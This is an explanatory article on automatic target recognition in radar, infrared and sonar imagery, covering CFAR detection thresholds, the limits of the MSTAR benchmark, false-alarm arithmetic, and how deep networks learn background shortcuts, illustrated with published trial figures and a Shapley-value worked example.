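# Why deep networks give spurious responses in automatic target recognition, and how such failures are explained

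## Automatic target recognition and the errors it makes

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to find objects of military interest in sensor data and classify them, for example as tanks, trucks or howitzers. The data may come from radar, infrared or visible-light cameras, or sonar. In the early decades of radar, trained operators did this work by listening to the returned signal. The main reason to automate it now is that high-resolution radars produce more imagery than the available analysts can read. Since the 2010s, most research systems have used deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to tell targets apart.

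A simple example of an error is software reporting a bush as a tank. *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning* (Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar real case, in which an airborne radar imaged an open field with four military vehicles and a group of trees on the right. A simple detector searched the image for patches brighter than their surroundings and marked the vehicles, but also five patches in the trees. These five are false alarms, meaning detections where there is no target. False alarms are one kind of spurious response, which is any detection or label without a corresponding target in the scene.

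A deep neural network then checked every marked patch and corrected the error by rejecting the five in the trees and keeping the vehicles. Deep networks can also cause this kind of error in other scenes, and the reason is then much harder to find because the network has millions of adjustable numbers, while the simple detector has one threshold.

### What the image shows

The radar in this example was a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a detailed image. It emits its own microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) includes an image of a golf course that shows individual trees and bushes, and even the flagpole on a putting green.

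A vehicle in a SAR image looks very little like a vehicle. Metal plates that meet at a corner send a strong echo back to the radar, while a smooth surface tilted away from it sends almost nothing. *Perspective on Explainable SAR Target Recognition* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a collection of separate bright points and short lines. The vehicle also casts a dark shadow on the side away from the radar, where the beam could not reach the ground, and this shadow preserves some of the vehicle's outline. The area around both is clutter, the returns from everything other than the target, such as grass, trees and buildings. A grainy pattern called speckle covers the whole image because echoes from many small reflectors interfere within each pixel.

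The bright points also change with the viewpoint. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a fairly small change in azimuth (the compass direction of view) or depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) can alter which points dominate. Two images of the same tank may therefore differ more than an image of a tank and one of a personnel carrier.

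Like vehicles, trees return strong echoes and cast shadows, so a detector that relies on brightness can mistake them for vehicles. The statistical distribution of the returned power can help distinguish the two, because a few very bright points account for much of the power from a vehicle, whereas the power from natural clutter is spread more evenly.

Other sensors have different weaknesses. An infrared camera records heat, so a tank stands out when its engine is warm but may not after a cold night. A visible-light camera records reflected light and shows familiar shapes and textures, but it needs daylight and clear air. Sonar is the most similar to SAR. It builds an image from sound echoes, in which an object on the seabed appears as a bright highlight with an acoustic shadow behind it, and rocks and sand ripples form the clutter.

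### The three-stage chain

Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the classical design in 1993. Novak and colleagues describe it as detection, followed by discrimination and then classification.

Detection receives the whole scene and returns a list of places worth a closer look. For each test cell in the image, the detector estimates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the clutter from a ring of 80 cells around it. A guard area separates the ring from the test cell, so that the target's own echoes do not spoil the estimate. If X is the brightness of the test cell, the detector declares a target wherever

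(X − μ) / σ > K

for a fixed threshold K. It then groups neighbouring detections and cuts out a region 120 feet square around each group. Engineers call this a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, because a fixed K gives a fixed rate of false alarms so long as the clutter follows a Gaussian distribution. High-resolution clutter usually does not, as Novak and colleagues concede, and the rate then drifts.

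The discrimination stage keeps those regions that resemble a target and gives a better estimate of their position and orientation. The 1993 program slid and rotated a vehicle-sized rectangle over each region to enclose as much energy as possible. It then measured how widely the brightness varied inside the rectangle, how the brightest points were arranged, and what share of the power came from the brightest 5% of points. A combination of these measures removed most of the natural clutter but kept most buildings and bridges.

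The classification stage takes each surviving region as an image chip, a small image cut out around one candidate object, and returns a class name or a rejection. The classifier compared each chip with 72 stored views each of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer, and chose the best match. If no match scored at least 0.7, it labelled the object clutter.

On five square kilometres of clutter, the chain cut false alarms from about 30 per square kilometre after detection to 3 after discrimination and 0.3 after classification. It also lost some of the vehicles under radar camouflage, keeping 82% after detection, 75% after discrimination and 70% after classification. It kept 100% of the uncamouflaged vehicles at every stage, but this is not a valid test because Novak and colleagues had trained the system on those same vehicles and set its thresholds until it handled them perfectly.

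Deep networks were easy to add to the chain because every stage can be treated as a classification problem, as *Deep learning in remote sensing* (2017) observes. Masarik and colleagues keep a CFAR detector as the first stage, then use one network to discriminate targets from clutter, a second to estimate the vehicle's orientation and a third to classify it. Other designs combine the stages. *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Furukawa, 2018) presents a single network that takes a scene of any size and maps the position, class and pose of each target it detects. For every pixel, the network computes twelve scores: ten for vehicle types, one for the front of a vehicle and one for background.

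Furukawa notes that most published networks replace only the last stage. Their input is a chip already cut out around a vehicle. Because they are not tested on the trees at the edge of the field, their test scores don't measure false alarms there. Many also lack the "clutter" output that the 1993 classifier had.

### How a network learns to label chips

The usual network for this work is a convolutional neural network (CNN). The one that rejected the trees receives a chip of 128 by 128 pixels, each a brightness value. Its first layer has 40 kernels, each a grid of 20 by 20 weights. The program places a kernel over one corner of the chip, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the kernel by one pixel and repeats until it has covered the chip. The sums form a 109 by 109 map of how strongly the kernel's pattern occurs at each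 place, so the 40 kernels produce 40 maps.

A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which shrinks the maps and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. Later layers run new kernels over these maps and so respond to combinations of patterns. The final layers take weighted sums of the resulting values. A discriminator produces one number, an estimate of the probability that the chip contains a target. A classifier for ten vehicles produces ten scores, which a final operation called softmax converts into positive numbers that add up to one. People read these numbers as probabilities and sometimes trust them too much.

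Nobody chooses the weights by hand, and this network has about 3.5 million of them. Training sets them. The program feeds in a chip whose label *y* is known, 1 for a target and 0 for clutter, and compares the output *p* with it by means of a loss:

loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

If the chip shows a target, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. It goes through the training chips many times. Masarik and colleagues used 50 passes to train their classifier.

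The loss is computed only from the network's output and the label. The network can therefore lower the loss by using any pattern that predicts the label in the training images, whether the pattern comes from the turret or from the grass next to the tracks.

### MSTAR and the meaning of 99%

Most of this research uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public collection of 1990s SAR image chips of military vehicles from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its usual version has ten vehicle types, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Each chip shows one centred vehicle at roughly one foot per pixel. In the standard test, a network trains on chips taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and then labels chips taken at 15 degrees. Guo and colleagues count 2,813 training chips and 2,818 test chips.

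*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) gives the score of deep networks on this test as about 99%. Masarik and colleagues reached 99.3% with their own classifier but attach almost no importance to the result, because they think the training and test data are so alike that nearly any reasonable technique should do as well. The T-72 in the test chips is the same individual vehicle as in the training chips, standing on the same patch of ground. The radar and image processing are identical, and the aircraft collected the two sets on successive passes. A network can therefore pass by memorising ten individual vehicles and the terrain they stood on. Masarik and colleagues report more than 70% accuracy from the background alone.

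Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, adds that every chip is the same size, the target is always in the middle with nothing else beside it, and the clutter is sparse. His paper is a short work in progress, but anyone can confirm these properties by looking at the chips. He seems right to recommend MSTAR for developing and debugging a model and to advise against using it to judge whether the model is fit for the field.

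Results from Masarik and colleagues partly show how much of the 99% depends on the similarity between training and test images. They trained the same classifier only on simulated images, computed from 3D models of the ten vehicles, and tested it on the real 15-degree chips. Accuracy fell to about 92%. The drop could reflect the loss of shared vehicles and ground, imperfections in the simulation, or both. The harder test was still more informative, because it revealed a difference between methods that a test with scores near 100% would tend to hide. Conventional template matching, trained on the same simulated images, reached only about 79%.

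Even the 92% comes from chips with a known vehicle in the centre, so it doesn't measure how well a model handles an unlisted vehicle, a bush or images from a new radar. Zhou and colleagues report that models trained under standard conditions often get worse when the depression angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor setting changes. They consider performance on MSTAR close to saturation and point to larger collections such as ATRNet-STAR, which has 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types.

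### Four kinds of error

A false detection is a report of a target where none exists. The trees in the field are one example. Another is the man-made clutter that reached Novak's classifier, which labelled 14% of it as armoured personnel carriers. The error is a false detection whichever vehicle the classifier names, because no vehicle was there. Engineers measure false detections as a probability of false alarm or as the number of false alarms per square kilometre.

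A missed target is a real target that the system fails to report. In the 1993 trial, the detector missed 18% of the camouflaged vehicles, and the later stages could not recover them because they never received those regions. The usual measure is the probability of detection. Lowering the threshold K raises this probability, but it also raises the false alarm rate because the system mistakes more trees for vehicles.

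In a wrong-label error, the system finds a real target but misidentifies it. Of the camouflaged tanks it received, Novak's classifier labelled 11% as personnel carriers. A confusion matrix, which tabulates true classes against assigned ones, shows which classes a system tends to confuse. A network that Milligan trained on MSTAR labelled every bulldozer correctly, but 28% of the chips it labelled "bulldozer" showed something else.

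The hardest error to notice is a correct label reached for the wrong reason. Guo and colleagues trained a simple CNN that labelled 93.8% of the MSTAR test chips correctly. For one correctly labelled chip, a T-72, they computed a heatmap, an image showing how much each region is estimated to have contributed to the output. It attributed part of the output to the background around the tank. They don't call this a fault, and say that someone must judge it against the physics of SAR. Their caution is fair, because the area around a tank can include its shadow, which is legitimate evidence of its shape, as well as bare ground, which is not. If the label depended on the ground, the network will fail when the tank moves elsewhere, but until then the label will count as correct in the confusion matrix.

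### What an explanation has to deliver

Guo and colleagues describe explanation as an interface between people and a model. It should help people understand what the model has learned, how it decided on a particular input and whether that decision is reliable. Someone deciding whether to field a system needs an explanation to show what caused an error and when it will recur.

The CFAR detector's false alarms are an example of a failure that has been explained successfully. The detector marked patches in the trees because their brightness relative to their surroundings exceeded the threshold. It follows that a lone tree in an open field should also trigger the detector, but a tree of the same brightness deep inside a uniform wood mostly should not, because the ring of cells around it is just as bright. Anyone with new imagery can test this prediction and could find it false.

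Suppose the network had accepted one of those trees as a vehicle. Saying that the tree "looked like a vehicle" to the network only restates the error. A heatmap would show which region of the chip the network relied on, but not which property of that region mattered. The preprocessing rules out some causes. Masarik and colleagues keep only a chip's brightest pixels (400 in their example) and rescale them before passing the chip to the network, so absolute brightness cannot be the cause and the shadow is very unlikely to be. The arrangement of the bright pixels remains a possible cause, but inspecting the network's 3.5 million weights would not show which arrangement is at fault.

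Most explanations of such networks are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. Guo and colleagues warn that these explanations only approximate the model and may not match what it does, so a convincing explanation can be wrong. Requiring an explanation to make a prediction gives some protection. An engineer who blames a false alarm on a row of bright points can delete the row and run the network again. If the network still detects a vehicle, the detection did not depend on the row.

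## False detections in full scenes

Every chip in the standard MSTAR test shows a vehicle. In a full scene, almost all the places the software examines contain no vehicle, and at one cell per square foot, a square kilometre has about 10.8 million cells. An error rate too small to notice in a test on chips can therefore produce hundreds of false alarms. In a three-stage system, the first false alarms come from the CFAR detector.

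### How the detector sets its threshold

The simplest version is the cell-averaging CFAR detector, which uses the mean of the surrounding clutter and ignores its spread. It works on power, the square of a cell's brightness. It averages the power of N cells in the ring around the test cell, multiplies this local clutter mean by a fixed factor and declares a detection if the test cell exceeds the product. The engineer chooses a false-alarm probability P, the chance that a cell of pure clutter crosses the threshold. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) gives the factor that should deliver it:

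threshold = local clutter mean × N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

For N = 16 and P = 0.0001, P^(−1/N) is 10^0.25, or about 1.778. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 16 gives a factor of about 12.5, so a cell must have 12.5 times the average power of its 16 neighbours.

The formula assumes that clutter power follows an exponential distribution, as speckle over uniform ground does. The chance that a cell exceeds t times the mean is then e^(−t). If the true mean were known, a factor of 9.2 would be enough, since e^(−9.2) is about 0.0001. But the detector estimates the mean from only 16 cells, and the estimate is sometimes too low, which lets clutter through. Allowing for this gives P = (1 + α/N)^(−N), where α is the factor, and solving for α gives the formula above. The small ring therefore raises the factor from 9.2 to 12.5, which causes the system to miss weaker targets. With 56 cells, the number that *Direction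 of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) uses, the factor would be about 10.

The clutter's strength no longer appears in the equation, so the engineer can set the factor without knowing how strong the clutter will be. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (2017) treats this as the defining property of a CFAR detector.

### How real clutter breaks the assumption

Trees and buildings contain a few very strong reflectors, so high values are more common than an exponential distribution predicts. Zhou and colleagues list the Weibull distribution as one alternative. With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.5, which describes very spiky clutter, a cell exceeds 9.2 times the mean about 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.01% under an exponential distribution. The two-parameter Lincoln detector is less affected by such changes because it also measures the spread, but its fixed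 K is still based on a Gaussian shape.

The ring may also cover different terrain from the test cell. Suppose the test cell lies just inside a wood whose mean power is ten times that of the field beside it, and 8 of the 16 ring cells fall on the field. The average is then too low for the wood. Even if the clutter on each side is exponential, the false-alarm probability rises to about 0.0055, or 55 times the chosen value. This is one reason tree lines produce so many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues note that a large window is more likely to straddle two kinds of terrain, so enlarging the ring to get a steadier average makes this error more common.

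Bright objects in the ring cause the opposite error, missed targets. In *An Improved Method for Detection of Stationary Targets*, Weatherwax (2005) added a block of closely packed vehicles to an MSTAR scene and ran the Lincoln detector on it. The detector missed many vehicles inside the block because their neighbours had raised the clutter mean. Weatherwax replaced the mean with the median, which a few bright cells hardly affect. The lower estimate lowers the threshold for nearby clutter too, so it may add false alarms. He also found that the measured spread over water is close to zero, so dividing by it makes a trivial bright spot look significant. He fixed this by setting a minimum spread.

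The false-alarm probability P that an engineer chooses for a detector does not guarantee the measured probability. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) distinguishes the chosen probability from the measured one, which is the number of false detections divided by the number of clutter cells.

### Why rare targets make most reports false

Even a detector that holds exactly to its chosen false-alarm rate can send an operator mostly false reports. Suppose a search covers 100 million cells, about nine square kilometres at one-foot spacing, and the scene contains 20 vehicles. At P = 0.0001, clutter crosses the threshold about 10,000 times. If the later stages reject 99% of these crossings and find 18 of the 20 vehicles, the operator receives 118 reports, of which only 18, or about 15%, are true.

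When tested on equal numbers of vehicle and clutter chips, the same later stages label 94.5% of the chips correctly, and about 99% of those they accept show a vehicle. Only the proportion of vehicles differs from the full-scene case. For even half of the reports from the full scene to be true, the later stages would have to reject 99.82% of the crossings without rejecting any more vehicles. This example counts each crossing as a separate report. Real systems group neighbouring crossings, which lowers the total but leaves the same imbalance between empty ground and vehicles.

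In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) trained networks to separate targets from clutter (other objects on the seabed), using patches that an energy detector had cut out of full sonar images. They tested each network on a location absent from its training data, which is a demanding test, but they also thinned out or duplicated the clutter patches until each location had about 30 for every 7 targets.

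Their best network had an F1 score of 92%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reports that are correct) and recall (the share of targets found). If both were 92%, the network wrongly accepted about 1.8% of the clutter patches. Their validation set, which they used to monitor training, has 159 non-targets for every target. At that ratio, the same error rates would give about three false reports for every true one.

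### Why learned detectors accept clutter

Some networks search the whole scene without a CFAR stage. A common design places candidate boxes of several shapes and sizes at regular positions over the image. For each box, the network computes a score between 0 and 1 and small corrections to the box's edges. The program discards boxes that score below a threshold and, where several others overlap heavily, keeps only the one with the highest score. Placing nine boxes at every eighth pixel in each direction of a 1,024 by 1,024 image gives 147,456 candidates. If the network wrongly accepts one background box in 10,000, an average of about 15 pass the threshold per image.

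In training, a box counts as a target if it overlaps a labelled vehicle closely enough, and as background otherwise. The loss covers only the training scenes, so if they contain no woods, the network is not trained to give trees low scores. Thousands of easy background boxes on bare ground can also outweigh, in the loss, the few boxes on rocks or parked lorries that the network most needs to learn from.

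Training backgrounds can matter a lot for infrared networks. These networks usually score every pixel instead of boxes and treat each connected patch above the threshold as one detection. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained 14 published networks under identical settings on three image collections and tested each on all three with a threshold of 0.5. One collection, SIRST, shows targets mainly against the sky, while another, IRSTD1k, adds ground scenes with woods and buildings.

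The network MSHNet, trained on IRSTD1k, found 93% of the targets in that collection's test images, and its false detections covered 11.5 pixels per million. When trained on SIRST, it found 89% of those targets, and its false detections covered 44.5 pixels per million. The collections differ in other ways, so the lack of woods and buildings in SIRST may not explain the whole increase.

Pixels per million is a poor guide to an operator's workload. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) points out that the measure can undercount small false detections and over-penalise large ones. The review also defines a count of false detections per frame, which is closer to what an operator sees. Pang and colleagues used images of 256 by 256 pixels, so 44.5 pixels per million is about three pixels per image. If a typical false detection covered ten pixels, one would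 appear in every three or four images, or about seven a second with a camera running at 25 frames a second.

In the error analysis, about one in ten of MSHNet's detections was false when it was trained and tested on IRSTD1k. On NUDT, which it had not trained on, the share was about one in four, including duplicate detections of real targets, and its detection rate fell to 77%. Across the networks, background interference was the largest source of error in locating targets.

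Small targets are hard to tell from clutter because they show so little detail. A vehicle measuring three metres by seven covers about 21 cells in a radar image with one-metre resolution and about 226 at one-foot resolution. At one metre, a building corner and a gun turret may each appear as a few bright cells. An infrared target can be even smaller, with no visible parts.

The threshold matters as much as the training data. Among the networks trained on NUDT, SeRankDet had the highest detection rate on IRSTD1k, at 94%, but its false detections covered 678 pixels per million. DNANet detected 85% of targets, with false detections covering 76 pixels per million. Both used a threshold of 0.5, but that score may not mean the same thing for both networks. Moore and colleagues avoid this problem by using the threshold that gives each network its best F1 score. That is fair for comparing networks,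 but someone using a system at sea has to set the threshold beforehand.

Another way to set the threshold is to start from an acceptable false-alarm rate, as *When marine radar target detection meets pretrained large language models* (2025) does for small targets on the sea surface. The method ranks the network's scores for clutter samples and sets the threshold so that 0.2% of them reach it. This links the score to a false-alarm rate, which an operator can understand. However, the ranked samples come from the test data, so the rate is correct there by construction and could differ in another sea. Each recording has roughly 8,000 such samples, so the threshold depends on the 16 highest scores, and a threshold for a rate of 0.01% would depend on only one. In the search of 100 million cells, a rate of 0.2% would produce 200,000 false alarms.

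### False alarms per square kilometre

Two later Lincoln Laboratory trials counted radar false alarms by area. Both used stored templates in the last stage, so their figures can't be used to predict how a deep network would perform, but they show how many targets were lost with each reduction in false alarms.

Novak, Halversen and colleagues (1995), in *Effects of Polarization and Resolution on the Performance*, searched 56 square kilometres of mixed clutter and tested the system on 136 images of tanks and howitzers under camouflage nets. They compared images from one polarisation channel (one combination of transmitted and received wave directions) with images that combined three channels to reduce speckle, and set the thresholds to keep the detection rate at each stage fixed. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, used 30 square kilometres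 of clutter, 1,528 target images and a CFAR threshold of K = 3.5. The table gives false alarms per square kilometre and the share of targets retained.

| Trial | After detection | After discrimination | After classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues, 1995: three channels, one-foot resolution | 62 (100%) | 13 (100%) | 0.11 (90%) |
| Novak and colleagues, 1995: one channel, one-foot resolution | 156 (100%) | 67 (100%) | 4.1 (90%) |
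| Novak and colleagues, 1997: one channel, one-metre resolution | 30 (95%) | 1 (90%) | 0.1 (80%) |

In the 1997 trial, the discrimination stage removed 875 false alarms and lost about 76 target images. The classifier then removed another 27 false alarms but lost about 150 target images, far more for each false alarm removed. The final false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms. If false alarms occur independently, its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.3 per square kilometre.

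In the 1995 counts with three channels, man-made objects such as buildings, cars and power lines made up 51% of the false alarms after detection and 63% after discrimination. With one channel, 229 false alarms remained at the end, and the classifier labelled 210 of them as tanks.

Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on the area to be searched. According to the 1997 article, the radar on Global Hawk, an unmanned aircraft, was expected to cover 140,000 square kilometres a day at one-metre resolution. At 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, a system that misses one vehicle in five would also produce 14,000 false alarms a day, or about one every six seconds. The new design's analysis team had two image analysts and a supervisor.

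### What the remedies cost

Raising the threshold is the easiest remedy, but the table shows that it also makes the system miss more real vehicles. Engineers can also collect false alarms from past searches, label them as clutter and retrain the system. These examples must look more like vehicles than ordinary clutter does, or the system would have rejected them already. A network that learns to reject them may therefore start to reject real vehicles too, so engineers need to retest its detection rate as well as its false alarms.

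Novak and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory did something similar in 1995. They tried every combination of three or more discrimination measures on the false alarms from their 56 square kilometres and kept the best one. Because they also used the test targets to choose it, the results in the table are optimistic. They then ran the same measures and thresholds on another 18 square kilometres, almost entirely covered by houses, roads and railways. The detector marked 4,133 places, discrimination left 1,019 and classification left 3, or about 0.17 per square kilometre. The chosen combination clearly also worked on clutter that had not been used to select it. However, the new area provided no new vehicles, so the test could not show whether the combination would lose targets elsewhere.

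Moore and colleagues build a related remedy into training by using focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the network already labels well. In their setting, a clutter patch to which the network already assigns a 99% probability of being clutter has one ten-thousandth of its normal weight, while a patch at 50% has a quarter. This focuses training on the difficult rocks. They use focal loss for all of their networks, so their results do not show how many targets it gains or loses.

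Better images can reduce false alarms without missing more targets. At the same 90% detection rate, combining three polarisation channels cut the final number of false alarms in the 1995 trial from 229 to 6. Finer resolution also helped. With one-metre images, the classifier removed only a few of the remaining false alarms. Novak and colleagues found that using one-metre images for detection and one-foot images for the later stages caused almost no loss of performance, and left the first search with one-sixteenth as much data to process. These improvements require a radar with the extra channels and the finer resolution.

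A system that combines different sensors, such as radar and infrared, needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each sensor's later stages accept 1% of clutter and 90% of vehicles, and their errors are independent. In the example with 10,000 false crossings and 20 vehicles, requiring both sensors to agree leaves about one false alarm and 16 vehicles. Accepting a report from either sensor leaves about 199 false alarms and nearly all 20 vehicles. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A parked civilian lorry with a warm engine can resemble a target on both sensors, so requiring agreement removes fewer false alarms than calculated. It also rejects a tank that infrared misses because the engine has been off overnight, even if radar shows the tank clearly.

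## Recognising the background instead of the target

Even when the earlier stages pass on a real vehicle, the classifier may identify it from the surrounding ground. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the collected data but is not a property of the target. For example, if every tank in a collection stood on the same wet field, wet grass would predict "tank" at least as well as a turret does.

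Training gives no preference to the turret. Take a tiny network with two inputs that labels chips as tank (*y* = 1) or truck (*y* = 0). The input x₁ is +1 if the chip shows turret-like bright points and −1 if not, and it agrees with the label in 90% of the training chips. The input x₂ is +1 for wet grass and −1 for dry grass, and it agrees with the label in all of them. The output *p* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, following the standard logistic curve. For the loss given earlier, a small change in the weight wⱼ changes the loss at the rate

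(*p* − *y*) xⱼ

Both weights start at zero, so *p* is 0.5 for every chip. The average upward push over the chips is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4 for the turret's weight, w₁, and 0.5 for the grass's weight, w₂. The grass's weight stays larger because the turret indicates the wrong class on 10% of the chips, and the loss on those chips can approach zero only if w₂ exceeds w₁. By the end of training, the predicted label matches the grass whenever the two inputs disagree.

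The usual safeguard is to test the network on labelled chips held back from training. This detects memorisation of the training chips but not reliance on the grass, because the tanks in the held-back chips stand on the wet field too. A network that relies on the grass therefore scores 100%. At a site where wet ground is unrelated to vehicle type, the same network scores 50%, although the turret alone would have given 90%. Choosing between networks by held-out score can even make matters worse, because an engineer comparing one that uses the turret with one that uses the grass will keep the second, which scores higher.

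### The network that learned the weather

The best-known story about a shortcut is about tanks. In the usual version, researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on photographs of a forest, some with camouflaged tanks and some without. It correctly labelled all the photographs held back for testing, but when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

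The tank story is probably untrue. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions dating back to the early 1990s, which disagree on almost every detail. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine, and in others under cloud. In still others, the network detected the time of day or, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told it in 2011, a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the date ranges from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War. No version can be traced to a report of the experiment. Any sources cited are later retellings, such as the one by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called the story a legend in a 1992 article but dropped the word in a book of the same year. *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to find the source, includes a 1998 version that sets the events in the 1980s and describes them as possibly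 apocryphal.

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described a likely origin of the tank story in a 2013 email. About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been made on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not claim that anyone had checked this. The essay proposes that people came to repeat his suggestion as if it were a finding, and then added the Pentagon and the failed test.

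The talk may have been based on real research at Philco-Ford, where Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built an early layered network in 1962–63 to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why no published reply to Fredkin exists. The group's preprocessing also used a Laplacian, which keeps edges and removes the overall brightness level, so a network trained on its output would have had trouble learning to recognise the weather. Nobody has shown that this was the research Fredkin heard about, but the account fits the dates and is much better supported than the legend.

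The essay also argues that modern networks are unlikely to fail in this way. Large photographic collections contain images from many cameras and places, so no simple shortcut works across all of them, and engineers routinely vary the brightness of images during training. This is a fair point about photographs from the internet, but it hardly applies to MSTAR, which has ten vehicle types, one radar and very little variety of ground.

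### Clutter that gives the class away

Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004), in *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR*, documented a real shortcut in images of tanks. As part of a research group testing classification methods on SAR images of stationary ground targets, they compared results on MSTAR with those from a second collection by QinetiQ, a British defence company, and examined target, clutter and shadow separately. Several methods owed their high MSTAR scores to clutter that was identical in the training and test images, and Schumacher and Rosenbach warned against expecting the same scores under real conditions.

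The clutter already contained class information, and any method that fits labels to pixels could find it. None of these classifiers was a deep network, so deep learning cannot be the root cause.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Mousa Shaya repeated the clutter test with ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network pretrained on photographs. He replaced the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128 by 128 chip with zeros in both training and testing, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still labelled 73.3% of the test chips correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When he removed only the central 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy was 74.9%, so the useful information is spread through the clutter rather than concentrated beside the vehicle. The central 64 by 64 pixels alone gave 98.5%, almost as high as the 99.1% from whole chips.

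A network does not need pretraining to recognise the background. Shaya's small CNN, trained from scratch, scored 80.6% on whole chips and 75.6% on chips without the central 48 by 48 pixels, an area large enough to cover most of the vehicles. Parts of some shadows probably remained visible outside that square, but the same CNN still scored 39.9% when only a frame 8 pixels wide was left.

These experiments trained a separate network on each kind of input, so they measure how much class information a region contains. A network trained on whole chips could in principle ignore the clutter and use only the vehicle.

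### Dividing a score among the regions

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much networks trained on whole chips use each part of the image. They divided each MSTAR chip into target, clutter and shadow using SARbake, a public set of outlines computed from 3D models of the vehicles. They then calculated each region's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it. Here the players are the three regions, and the payoff is the network's score for the correct class before softmax.

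The Shapley value of region *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all regions, and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain *i*, including the empty group. |S| is the number of regions in the group, and v(S) is the network's score when only those regions keep their real pixels. Li and colleagues fill the other regions with faint random noise. The difference v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S) is how much revealing region *i* raises the score. With three regions, the factor multiplying this difference is 1/3 if *i* is revealed alone, 1/6 for each case in which it joins one other region, and 1/3 if it joins both.

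Suppose a network gives these invented scores for one chip of a T-72:

| Regions visible | Score for "T-72" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Target | 4 |
| Clutter | 3 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Target and clutter | 9 |
| Target and shadow | 7 |
| Clutter and shadow | 4 |
| All three | 12 |

Clutter adds 3 to the score on its own, 5 when the target is already present, 3 when the shadow is and 5 when both are. Its Shapley value is 3/3 + 5/6 + 3/6 + 5/3 = 4. The same calculation gives the target 4/3 + 6/6 + 6/6 + 8/3 = 6 and the shadow 1/3 + 3/6 + 1/6 + 3/3 = 2. The three values add up to the full score of 12, so clutter accounts for one third of it.

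In simpler tests, hiding only the clutter would lower the score by 5, and showing only the clutter would raise it by 3. These figures differ because the network uses the regions in combination. The target and clutter together score 9, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate scores. Li and colleagues also measured this surplus for the three pairs of regions, and in seven of their eight networks it was largest for target and clutter. Clutter therefore affected those networks partly through how they combined it with the target.

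Some regions have negative values because they lower the score for the correct class. To compare networks, Li and colleagues divided each region's value by the sum of the three absolute values. They tested three networks designed for SAR and five general image networks, and averaged the results over five runs. The table also includes results from their re-weighting experiment, in which they changed the brightness of the clutter.

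| Network | Weights (millions) | Clutter's share | Test accuracy | Clutter's share after re-weighting | Test accuracy after re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9% | 95.7% | 6.6% | 90.3% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1% | 97.2% | 11.2% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0% | 92.8% | 24.2% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.3% | 93.1% | 23.9% | 83.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2% | 95.8% | 22.5% | 90.8% |
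| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39.4% | 95.8% | 36.9% | 86.5% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 37.8% | 98.0% | 36.3% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 27.8 | 49.7% | 98.2% | 45.3% | 95.2% |

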